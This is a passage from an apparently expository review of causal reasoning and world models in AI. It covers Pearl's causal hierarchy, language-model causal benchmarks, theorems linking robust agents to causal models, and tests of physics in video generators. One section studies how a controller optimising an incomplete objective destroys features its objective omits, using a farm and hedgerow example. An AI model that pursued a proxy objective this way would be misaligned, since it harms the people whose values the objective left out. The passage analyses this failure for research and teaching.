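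The second pair of calculations assumed that nothing except lushness affects both ladybirds and outbreaks, which the records can't confirm. Ants could make this assumption false, because they drive off ladybirds and protect aphids from other predators. If ants caused the whole difference between 60% and 90%, releasing ladybirds in a lush garden would have no effect on outbreaks, but the records would look the same.

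Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost any structural causal model, complete data from one level leave some questions at the next level unanswered. The probability of drawing an exception at random from any smooth distribution of models is zero. Between observation and intervention, there are no exceptions. For every model, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention, so neither more observations nor a larger computer would help distinguish the two.

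Similarly, experiments do not fully determine counterfactuals. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% both with and without a treatment. The treatment may do nothing, or half of the patients may recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Every trial would give the same result in both cases. But a patient who died after taking the treatment would have died anyway in the first case and survived without it in the second.

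In the garden example, suppose the figures for poor gardens come from a perfect experiment. One poor garden had no ladybirds and suffered an outbreak. Would ladybirds have prevented it? Out of 100 poor gardens, 30 would have an outbreak without ladybirds and 10 would have one with them. If those 10 are all among the 30, the chance that this garden would have had an outbreak even with ladybirds is one third. If none of those 10 are among the 30, which would mean that ladybirds cause outbreaks in some gardens, the chance is zero. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because no garden is observed both with and without ladybirds.

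The theorem shows that drawing causal conclusions requires some causal knowledge to begin with. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible, and often a modest assumption is enough, such as the one about lushness.

### What a model can learn by reading about experiments

Pearl argued that a machine learning system that only optimises some property of its observed data stays at the level of association, whatever that property is. A language model trained to predict text looks like a clear example.

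But a collection of text contains reports of interventions, such as "we released ladybirds in twenty greenhouses and the aphids declined", as well as records of which gardens had ladybirds and which had aphids. Although a model only observes the text, it could learn what releasing ladybirds does by learning to predict such reports, without inferring it from how often ladybirds and aphids occur together. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the causal knowledge was already in the data.

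In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call this a "loop hole" and use it to criticise language models. Their example is that temperature falls with altitude. A scientist can work out which causes which from measurements and suitable assumptions, whereas a language model can get the answer from Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only because their training data contained the relevant causal facts and repeating those facts reduces their training error. On this view, the models are "causal parrots" that recite what people have found out.

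Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved this. A proof would require identifying the source of the causal facts in the training data and showing that these facts are the answers training favours most, which they consider infeasible or extremely difficult. They tested only the models' answers. One test had 20 questions, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. Three older models, GPT-3, Luminous and OPT, got between 20% and 50% right. GPT-4 got them all right, but the questions may have been in its training data, because an earlier version of the paper was public.

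Another of their results seems to count against the conjecture. GPT-4 also answered all six questions about chains of invented things with names like "Quab" and "Wahrg", and it could not have learned what causes a Quab from text about the world. It had probably learned the pattern of such arguments from text, as a defender of the conjecture could reply, but a pattern that gives correct answers about any new subject is much more than a stock of memorised facts.

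Learning a causal fact from text also does not seem to count against a model in itself. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never studied a smoker's lungs. Zečević and colleagues accept that people often recall causal facts in this way, but they think that learning from physical measurements comes closer to understanding. It seems to matter more whether the learner can go on to answer questions not answered in the text.

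### Learning how to find causes

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue that critics who call language models parrots confuse passive data with observational data. Data are passive if the learner had no part in collecting them, and observational if nobody intervened to produce them. A learner that reads the results of someone else's experiment is therefore using data that are passive but not observational.

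They also showed that a system can learn from passive data how to discover causal links that don't appear in the data. They built simulated systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert program first intervened on each variable and observed the results. It then chose the intervention that would raise a particular variable the most. The researchers trained a network only to imitate records of the expert's actions.

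D never influenced E in the training records, even indirectly. The network then chose its own actions in systems where D was the main influence on E, or part of the main causal path to E. It earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

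Through passive training, the network learned a procedure for finding causes and using them. It couldn't have memorised a link between D and E, because its training contained no such link. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network had to run its own interventions at test time rather than only observe.

Lampinen and colleagues found something similar with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The model was given objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and a hidden rule determined which of these features mattered. It could alter an object to test a feature. It received four worked examples in which the rule always involved one of two features, and then had to discover a rule about the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

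The network learned in small, tidy worlds from an expert that never ran a bad experiment. Lampinen and colleagues also expect systems that learn by acting to develop more robust causal strategies than systems that only imitate. Their results show that predictive training doesn't rule out this kind of causal skill, but not how much of it language models have.

### Tests with familiar and unfamiliar names

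Two benchmarks dominated the early attempts to answer it. CLadder (2023) has roughly 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question states the causal structure and the numbers needed, so the test measures only whether a model can carry out the reasoning. GPT-4 scored 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

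Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell which causal conclusions follow from a set of correlations. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that the test's creators used formal rules of causal discovery to generate more than 200,000 examples. Training on such examples could improve models, but *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) notes that even the best of them lost much of its accuracy when researchers renamed the variables or paraphrased the statements.

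A model may answer a question about smoking and cancer from what it already knows, without using the information in the question. To check for this, Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced the names in CLadder questions with labels such as X₁ and X₂, which leaves the correct answers unchanged. They tested 14 models with public parameters, ranging in size from 3.8 billion to 671 billion parameters. On questions about interventions, the average score of the five smallest models fell by 7.6 points, from 61.8% to 54.2%. The average for the nine larger models fell by 6.7 points, so size made little difference to the drop. Among the smaller models, the drop reached 21.3 points on questions about vaccines, a subject on which people have written many opinions.

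This is fairly good evidence that these models relied partly on familiar words. Yu and Zhou also argue that renaming doesn't simply make questions harder, because scores on observational questions hardly changed. But the smaller models scored about 51% on those questions with either set of names, so renaming could hardly have lowered their scores.

The reported losses are larger on two other tests, including nearly 30 points for the larger models on CRASS, a set of everyday counterfactual questions. These losses are harder to interpret. CRASS questions don't supply a causal structure, so replacing every noun can remove information that the answer depends on. For example, nobody can say what would have happened if an X₁ had fallen into an X₂.

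The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which would make questions about probability harder for most people. The failures with new names don't seem permanent. In *Vernier* (2026), two Qwen models answered every renamed intervention question correctly after the researchers applied a corrective method, although the test set had only 200 questions across all three levels.

Some newer models still confuse the levels. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) measured "rung collapse", in which a model treats a question about intervention as one about association. On CLadder's intervention questions, the rate was 31.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47.6% for GPT-5.4-nano, a small model.

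Counterfactuals have been harder still. *CounterBench* (2025) used 1,200 formal counterfactual questions with nonsense names, and most models did about as well as random guessing. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gave models short computer programs with a hidden variable and asked what a program would have produced from a different input. To answer, a model first had to infer the hidden value from the actual output. A matching set of intervention questions gave the model that value. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on the intervention questions about code but scored less than half on the counterfactual ones. They could work out the consequences of a change, but often failed when they also had to work backwards from what had happened. These are models from 2025, and newer ones may have improved.

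### When a model can run the experiment

A system that can act can also learn the effects of an intervention by experiment. In the garden example, a grower could toss a coin for each garden, releasing ladybirds on heads and removing them on tails. About half of the gardens in each group would then be lush, and the outbreak rates would be near 35% and 60%, even if the grower had never noticed that lushness matters. Biologists use the same logic when they switch off a gene in some cells but not others.

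Some theorems link an agent's success at its goals to causal knowledge, and developers can let language models run experiments in simulated or real laboratories. But a model that can run experiments won't necessarily run good ones. A common test uses a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that agents built on language models reliably discover the rule when any one of these objects is enough, but fail when the machine needs two together. Human adults have a similar bias, whereas young children explore with fewer preconceptions.

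*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could find the direct causes of an outcome by choosing observations and interventions within a limited budget. Across 3,802 attempts by 13 models, almost all failures occurred because agents designed experiments that couldn't isolate an effect, left out possible causes, or collected too little data. Agents rarely failed at the later step of judging conflicting evidence. With a bigger budget and better tools, they tested more possible causes but still didn't hold the others fixed while testing one. A grower would make the same mistake if she released ladybirds and cut back lush growth on the same day. If the aphids then declined, she couldn't tell which change was responsible.

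The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained could copy a sound experimental design, because its expert always intervened on the variables one by one. The agents in *Causal Discovery Bench* had to design their own experiments, so their results don't conflict with the network's success.

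## What pursuing goals makes an agent represent, and what it leaves out

An agent that designs poor experiments may still learn to act well by trial and error. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that such an agent might need no internal model, because it can keep looking at the world instead. Others have tried to prove that no agent can reliably achieve its goals without a model of what those goals depend on.

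### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* in 1970. The usual example, which *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* also uses, is a thermostat. It measures the varying outside temperature and sets the heating, and the outside temperature and the heating together determine the room temperature. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which here means giving the room temperature the lowest possible entropy.

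Suppose that on cold nights a thermostat sometimes uses a high setting and sometimes a low one, so the room reaches either 20 or 15 degrees. Always using the same setting would make the temperature more predictable. The proof generalises this. An optimal regulator never needs to vary its response to a given state, and the simplest optimal regulators never do. Their behaviour is a fixed function from states to responses, and Conant and Ashby called that function a model.

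This is a very weak sense of "model". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) objects that the claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. The function can even give the same response in every state. If a cellar's walls are so thick that its temperature never changes with the heating off, a heating switch fixed at "off" counts as a model of the weather. Predictability is also a strange measure of success, since a room that is always freezing is perfectly predictable.

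Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, for example, allows chance to affect the outcome. But the thermostat still has only one task, under one fixed set of conditions. More recent theorems get stronger conclusions by requiring an agent to cope with many conditions or many goals.

### Coping with changed conditions

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must know to keep doing well when its environment changes. Their agent makes a single decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and on some variables in the environment. It may observe all, some or none of these variables. Its decision doesn't affect them, so the setting resembles forecasting or diagnosis more than treatment.

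Somebody then intervenes on the environment. They might fix a variable at some value, shift it by a constant, or swap its two values. Richens and Everitt call these local interventions, because a variable's new value depends only on what its own value would have been. They also allow mixtures, in which chance decides which intervention takes place. The agent knows what kind of change has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret is

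regret = expected payoff of the best policy − expected payoff of the agent's policy

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Suppose the agent's regret stays below some bound δ under every mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment, we can then work out an approximate causal model from the agent's policies. The model covers every variable that influences the payoff and specifies which variables affect which, and how strongly. It is exact when regret is zero. For small δ, its error grows in proportion to δ, and it may omit the weakest causal links.

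We can see how the proof works using the gardens from the previous section, where outbreaks would occur in 35% of gardens if somebody put ladybirds in all of them, and in 60% if somebody removed them all. Imagine a forecaster that earns 1 for correctly predicting "outbreak" or "no outbreak" and 0 for a mistake. We can see its forecasts, but we don't know the percentages. We tell it that a garden has received either ladybirds, with probability q, or an artificially started outbreak, with probability 1 − q. Then

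chance of an outbreak = 0.35q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.65q

An ideal forecaster says "outbreak" when q is small and "no outbreak" when q is large. It switches when the chance is one half, at q ≈ 0.77. By varying q and noting the switch, we can recover the unknown probability p of an outbreak after a release:

1 − q(1 − p) = ½, so p = 1 − 1/(2q) ≈ 0.35

If we instead mix removing ladybirds with artificially preventing outbreaks, the switch gives us 0.60. The two figures differ, so ladybirds must influence outbreaks. Repeating the exercise while also making each garden lush or poor would recover all four percentages in the original table.

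The premise concerns only which decision the agent makes, whereas the conclusion covers the causal relations among all the variables that affect the payoff, even ones the agent never observes. A sceptic could object, with some justification, that the premise already contains the conclusion, since an agent that does well under every intervention obviously knows a lot about interventions. But it is not obvious that the agent's decisions alone would contain information about all those causal relations.

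The theorem doesn't explain how an agent could become this robust. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't settle a causal question, no training method can produce an agent whose robustness depends on the answer. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, and it means that training for robustness implicitly requires causal discovery.

### Achieving many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment the same and varied the goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. From any given state, each action has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. A table of these transition probabilities is a world model because it lets someone simulate the results of any series of actions.

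Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability V, this agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)V, where δ is its failure rate.

Consider a greenhouse that is either infested or clear each week, and an agent that can release ladybirds or wait. Suppose that a release in an infested week makes the next week clear with probability 0.7. We want to find this number by watching the agent's choices, so we set it a slightly odd goal. It must release ladybirds in ten infested weeks, letting the aphids return in between, and the releases must work either at most r times or more than r times. The agent has to commit itself to one of these options at the start. Their chances of success are:

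| r | At most r successes | More than r successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. We can infer from this switch alone that the unknown probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 releases instead of ten, the range would shrink to about 0.69 to 0.70. We could recover the whole table of transition probabilities by asking similar questions about every state and action.

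An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong place, so the estimate is less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that, for a transition with true probability P, there is an estimate that satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P = 0.7, the error is at most 0.09 for a perfect agent at a depth of 51. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals up to a depth of 501. Even poor performance on very long goals therefore requires accurate knowledge. But the bound is weak for rare events. If P = 0.001, the error at a depth of 51 can be up to 0.006, six times the true probability, so a perfect score at that depth wouldn't show that the agent had learned about a rare disease.

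Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

An exception is an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its first action. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, a grower who wants a pest-free greenhouse next week should release ladybirds if that works 70% of the time and waiting works 20% of the time, but also if the figures are 40% and 30%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind place no limits on any individual transition probability.

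Even a perfect table of transition probabilities can fit more than one causal explanation. Suppose that ants and aphids are always either both abundant or both scarce, with equal probability each week, whatever the agent does. The table would be the same whether ants protect the aphids or aphids attract the ants, and an agent that plans with its usual actions doesn't need to know which is true. But if someone invents a trap that removes only the ants, the agent can't tell whether the aphids will decline. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same conditions.

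### Bets, averages and a single goal

These results assume an agent that never acts at random. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything and that its failure rate is limited on every goal in the test set. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) weakens all three assumptions. He proves selection theorems, which establish what an agent must have inside it given how well it performs.

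His agent bets on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. If the event's probability differs from one half by m, and the agent backs the less likely side with probability w, then the fraction of achievable success it loses is

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

An agent that always bets against an event with an 80% chance has a regret of 0.75. If the chance is 51%, the regret is only 0.04. Good average performance therefore shows that the agent can tell which outcome is more likely in clear-cut cases, but shows little about close ones.

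This also applies to an agent's memory. Two greenhouses may look equally infested today, even though parasitic wasps arrived in one last week. If the right bet for next month clearly differs between the two, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must do badly in at least one. So an agent with low average regret on such bets must remember something about the wasps.

Nayebi's results have limits, some of which he proves. When the agent can see the full state, its choices reveal roughly what each action does, but in general not what would have happened if it had acted differently. To do well on the bets, an agent needs to make only the distinctions they test. He also shows that two agents that do well on the same bets, and draw no unnecessary distinctions, must sort situations in the same way. Another explanation for why separately trained networks come to resemble each other, then,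 is that they may have faced similar tests, whether or not those tests captured the structure of reality.

At the opposite extreme is an agent with one fixed goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much we learn about an environment from being told which policy is best in it. They assumed that we start out knowing nothing, with every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. The policy always takes the same action in the same state, and the reward depends only on which states occur. If there are n states and m actions, the answer is

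information = n log₂ m bits

There are mⁿ possible policies. Harwood and colleagues show, by relabelling the actions, that each policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore leaves only 1/mⁿ of the possible environments.

In the greenhouse, with two states and two actions, this is two bits. If the reward is for clear weeks, the best policy shows which action is more likely to lead to a clear week in each state, infested or clear. It doesn't show any of the four probabilities. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, but the best policy for one goal carries only about 46 bits about them in total. Harwood and colleagues' result covers only perfect policies without memory, but it suggests that most of what the 2025 theorem recovers comes from the variety of goals rather than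 success at any one of them.

### Whether real agents meet the conditions

Richens and Everitt require an agent to perform well under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable. For a real greenhouse, that would include changes in humidity, daylight, plant varieties, fungal disease and staff behaviour. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the combinations. Some systems fall well short of this requirement even in much simpler settings, as the transformer trained on taxi rides did when researchers forced it to take detours.

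The theorems may be more useful in reverse. If a system has no adequate causal model of something its payoff depends on, it must do badly under some change in conditions. Good scores on familiar cases can't rule this out. Richens and Everitt expect that a partially robust agent has learned part of the causal model. This seems plausible, but their theorem doesn't establish how much of the model the agent has learned.

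The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, as does Nayebi's recovery of transition probabilities. We could ask the greenhouse agent about repeated releases because the aphids always came back. But changes in living things are often irreversible. A dead plant doesn't recover and an extinct species doesn't return, so nobody can set an agent the goal of driving the same species extinct at most three times out of ten. An agent might still learn the probability of extinction from many similar populations, but this proof doesn't show that it must. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that where it isn't feasible to learn how an environment works, there is no guarantee that any agent will succeed at long tasks.

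Even if an agent met every condition, it might not use the model recovered from its policy. As with prediction, a huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation could do the same job, and the extraction procedure would work just as well on it. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy contains the information needed for a world model. They don't claim that the agent plans with that model, and they make no claims about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

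One reply is that no real system could store such a table, because the number of goals and situations grows far too quickly. A network of limited size has to compress the table, and an obvious way is to model the environment and work out each action from that model. This seems a good reason to expect a very capable agent to have an internal model. But it relies on an assumption about how networks compress, which researchers would have to check by looking inside them.

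### What an objective leaves out

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only the variables that influence the payoff, so it doesn't require an agent to represent side effects that don't influence it. A controller rewarded for crop yield may need to represent rain and soil, because yield depends on them, but it doesn't need to represent what its pesticide does to a river downstream unless the river affects the crop.

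An agent can also know about the river and still ignore it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a person who values several features of the world, all competing for limited resources, and an agent whose objective mentions only some of them. They proved that if the agent keeps increasing its score on the objective until it settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. While an omitted feature is above that level, the agent can raise its score by moving the resources that support it to features the objective mentions.

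Suppose that a farmer has 100 hectares to divide between crops and flowering hedgerow, and values the result at

value = ln(crop hectares) + ln(hedgerow hectares)

The logarithms mean that halving the hedgerow is always equally bad, however much is left. The farmer's controller, however, is rewarded only for cropland, which starts at 10 hectares:

| Crops | Hedgerow | Value to the farmer |
|---|---|---|
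| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At first the controller makes the farmer better off, so a short trial would look like a success. Beyond 50 hectares, every further gain for the controller makes the farmer worse off, and the value falls without limit as the hedgerow disappears. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that losses can become this severe, roughly, when the omitted features can fall far enough and no amount of the others would make up for it.

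This argument depends on competition for resources. If the hedgerow grew only on slopes too steep to plough, the controller would have no reason to clear it. The example also assumes that the crops don't need the hedgerow, but in agriculture, forestry and fisheries, things omitted from an objective often support the things it includes.

### Ignorance and indifference

Now suppose that wild bees nest in the hedgerow and pollinate the crops. If h is the number of hectares of hedgerow, let the harvest be

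harvest = (100 − h) × (50 + h) / 100

We can compare three controllers. The first models the harvest as depending only on the area of cropland. The second uses the correct formula for the harvest and maximises only the harvest. The third uses the same formula but maximises ln(harvest) + ln(h), so the hedgerow also counts for its own sake.

| Controller | Hedgerow kept | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant of the bees | 0 | 50 |
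| Knows about the bees, values only the harvest | 25 | 56 |
| Knows about the bees, values harvest and hedgerow | 61 | 43 |

The ignorant controller fails by its own standard, and could correct its mistake by learning about pollination. The indifferent controller makes no mistake about the farm. It keeps a quarter of the land as hedgerow because that produces the largest harvest. A better model of the farm wouldn't make it keep more hedgerow, and might make it keep less. If it learned that rented honeybees could pollinate the crop cheaply, it would clear the remaining 25 hectares.

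People who say that an AI system "doesn't understand" ecological dependencies can mean either of these failures. Richens and Everitt help explain why the two are separate by showing that a causal model is enough to find good policies for any payoff defined on the same variables. A controller that neglects the hedgerow and one that protects it can therefore share exactly the same model, so better knowledge of the dependencies doesn't determine how an agent will act on it.

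It may be hard to tell from behaviour whether a controller fails to represent that bees depend on a hedgerow, or represents this but has no goal that involves bees. If the crops don't need bees, it would clear the whole hedgerow in either case. An experimenter could give the controller a new goal, such as increasing the number of bees, and see whether it succeeds without further training. Success would show that it already had the relevant information, but failure would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because a controller might represent a dependency and still plan badly with it. Probing its internal states could help to separate these possibilities. Language models have usually been trained on a lot of text about bees, so we shouldn't assume that one lacks the information when it leaves bees out of a farm plan.

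Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest two remedies for incomplete objectives. The person can keep revising the objective as results come in, or the objective can refer to the whole state of the world, for example by penalising changes to features it would otherwise omit. Both address indifference, but neither works well if nobody has noticed the relevant feature. A farmer who never counts the bees won't revise the objective to protect them. Penalising harm to the bees won't help either if the controller can't foresee how clearing a hedgerow will affect them.

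## Whether models of video and weather learn physical laws

Models that generate video or forecast the weather learn mainly from records of things like rolling balls and storms. Physicists know the laws that govern these things, so researchers can check whether the models' predictions obey those laws. It is harder to check whether a controller has modelled bees and hedgerows correctly, because nobody has a complete set of equations for them.

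### How a video generator learns

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used a common design, modelled on OpenAI's video generator Sora. One network compresses each training video into a smaller array of numbers. A second network receives that array with random noise mixed in, along with the video's opening frames, and learns to remove the noise. To make a new video, a user supplies the opening frames, and the second network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a clean array remains. The first network then turns this array into frames. Many generators also take a written description, called a prompt.

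A physics simulator calculates where each object is and how fast it is moving from its state a moment earlier. A generator of this kind instead works on all the frames together, so nothing in its design forces a ball's later positions to follow from its earlier ones.

Realistic frames don't show that a video generator has learned physical laws. Training rewards resemblance to real video, and most of a video is background, light and texture. A ball 12 pixels across covers less than 1% of a frame 128 pixels square, so a generator can get nearly all of the picture right and still put the ball in the wrong place.

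### Simulated balls inside and outside the training range

Kang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on simulated videos of balls that moved at a constant speed, collided, or fell in a curve. Each network received three opening frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. The researchers then compared the ball's velocity in the generated video with its true velocity. For constant motion, a network with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, gave these results:

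| Test | Average velocity error |
|---|---|
| Perfect videos, measured in the same way | 0.010 |
| Generated videos, speeds and sizes inside the training range | 0.012 |
| Generated videos, speeds and sizes outside it | 0.427 |

The network was nearly as accurate as the measuring method allowed inside the range, but its error was about 35 times larger outside it, and more data didn't reliably reduce it. A smaller network had an error of 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

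When Kang and colleagues trained a network only on fast balls and then showed it a slow one, the generated ball tended to speed up towards the speeds in the training videos. If the training videos also included mirror images, so that some balls moved the other way, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction partway. In another test, where the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares, the network turned a blue ball into a blue square straight after the opening frames. It made this kind of error in all 1,400 test cases. The researchers concluded that the networks copy the nearest training case, and that colour counts most in deciding which case is nearest, followed by size, speed and shape.

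It isn't obvious that the networks should have passed this test, because the training videos fit both the rule that a ball keeps its speed and the rule that every ball is fast. Nothing in the data favours the first rule, so a preference for it would have to come from the network's design or from wider experience, such as people have from seeing things move at many speeds. When the researchers instead left a gap in the middle of the training speeds, the networks mostly filled it in correctly if it was narrow but did badly if it was wide.

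The networks also did much better at combining familiar things. In a harder simulated world, each scene contained four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which fell and knocked into one another. When the largest network was trained on 6 of the 70 possible combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of new combinations physically wrong. Training on 60 combinations reduced this to 10%. Released video generators learn from far more varied footage than either experiment used, so they might have learned more general rules.

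### Scores on filmed experiments

Researchers disagree about whether a model could ever learn physical laws just by watching. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) set out the main arguments in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* Defenders say that a model can't predict the next frame without knowing, for instance, that things fall down. Critics say that a model which only watches can't separate causes from correlations, because it never intervenes. The critics' conclusion doesn't follow, because a video can record someone else's intervention, such as a hand pushing over a domino. Lampinen and colleagues made the same point about text.

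To test released generators, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments, each from three angles. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes. A model receives the start of the video, or a single frame from it, and must generate the next five seconds. The benchmark, called Physics-IQ, mainly scores how well the moving areas in the generated video match those in the real one:

overlap = area that moves in both videos / area that moves in either

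If 100 square centimetres move in each video and 50 of them coincide, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. Because no experiment repeats perfectly, the researchers filmed each one twice and set the scale so that the match between two real takes scores 100%. The best model they tested scored 29.5%. A model's score had no clear relation to how realistic its videos looked.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the test and found that it caused some of this shortfall. About a third of the prompts were unclear, and some were wrong. Many of the real videos also contained movement unrelated to the experiment. With these problems corrected and the prompts rewritten to suit each model, six newer generators scored between 25 and 35 out of 100. The highest published score on the original version was 62.6, so scores on that version have risen a good deal since 2025.

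These figures are hard to interpret as measures of physical knowledge. Rewriting the prompts raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5 on the corrected benchmark, and much of the improvement came from reducing unwanted camera movement. A generator can also lose points for a video that is physically possible but differs from the filmed take. Tests that vary one thing at a time are more informative.

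### Balls that roll over barriers too high for them

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, gave nine recent generators pictures of a ball at the top of a track and changed only the track. Conservation of energy limits what the ball can do. If it starts from rest at height h₀ and we ignore friction and rolling, its speed v at height h satisfies

v² = 2g(h₀ − h)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At its starting height the ball has no speed left, and it can't go higher, because v² would be negative. The researchers put barriers higher than the starting point in its way, and the generated balls rolled over 43 of 49 of them.

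The generators' balls sped up and slowed down as the track dipped and rose. But on a long, steady slope they had at most about a third of the acceleration that physics implies for a ball that takes as long to cover the track. The pattern fitted a ball that responds to the slope it is on and loses the effect of earlier slopes within a fraction of a second, whereas a real ball's speed depends on its whole descent. *Apple-π* (2026) found a similar weakness in a different test, where video models did worse when the result of one physical process became the starting point for another.

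*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) warns that an apple may fall in a generated video only because the prompt described it falling. Li and colleagues' results suggest this happens often. In one setup, a ball bounced off paddles above a tray. The ball reached the tray in every video Seedance 2.0 generated when the prompt mentioned the tray, but in 33% of videos when the prompt specified only that the ball moved under gravity.

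Even the apparent strength of gravity depended on the requested clip length. If a generator stretches a fall to fill the clip, the fall takes 8/3 times as long in an eight-second clip as in a three-second one. Since the distance fallen, ½gt², is the same in both, g should appear (8/3)², or about 7, times higher in the three-second clip. The measured ratio was between 5.6 and 7.3.

Some of these errors may be easy to correct. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) found that most generators broke Galileo's rule that dropped objects fall at the same rate. Further training on only 100 examples partly fixed the errors in two versions of the generator Wan, and the improvement carried over to situations outside the examples, such as balls on slopes. This suggests that the networks already represented something useful about falling, although partly correcting how objects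 fall is far short of a general grasp of mechanics.

### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, thinks the field needs a different kind of model. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he thinks language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but won't lead to real intelligence. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

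The amount a child sees is not a strong argument by itself. People born blind take in far less through the senses than sighted people, yet know a great deal about the world, including what many animals look like. LeCun could answer that blind people touch things, move about and find out what happens. Action is central to his alternative too. In an interview quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he described a world model as enabling an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions".

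LeCun also wants models to stop predicting every pixel. Suppose a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day. A video generator has to draw every leaf, even though nobody could predict how each leaf will move and it makes no difference to the ball. *A Survey* (2025), a review of world models for robots, describes V-JEPA, a model LeCun proposed that predicts missing parts of a video as abstract representations instead. Its method is called joint embedding prediction, and works as follows:

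1. Hide part of a video, and use a network called an encoder to turn the visible part into embeddings.
2. Use a second encoder to produce embeddings for the hidden part.
3. Train a third network, the predictor, to work out the hidden embeddings from the visible ones.
4. Adjust the predictor and the first encoder to reduce the distance between the predicted embeddings and the actual ones.

Training could easily make the predictions perfect but useless by making both encoders give every video the same embedding. Developers can prevent this by making the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first, so that training can't directly change the target to make it easier to predict.

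The method lets the encoders drop details that are hard to predict, such as the leaves, but some of those details may be important. A hairline crack in a branch may be almost invisible until the branch breaks, and the penalty doesn't guarantee that the encoders will keep it.

To use such a model for planning, developers add an action to the predictor's input. Suppose a robot must move a cup, and two numbers in the embedding track the cup's position. They are (0, 0) now and (3, 1) in a picture of the goal. The model predicts that pushing right would give (2, 0) and pushing forward would give (0, 2). The first is 1.4 away from the goal and the second is 3.2 away, so the robot pushes right, looks again and repeats the calculation. The predictor has to learn what tends to happen next and also what each action does, which is knowledge of interventions in Pearl's sense.

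LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI, to develop world models. When he spoke about it in July 2026, the company was still building them and had not yet achieved its aim of a system that understands the physical world as a child or an animal does. The available measurements are of Meta's models.

### Testing models for surprise

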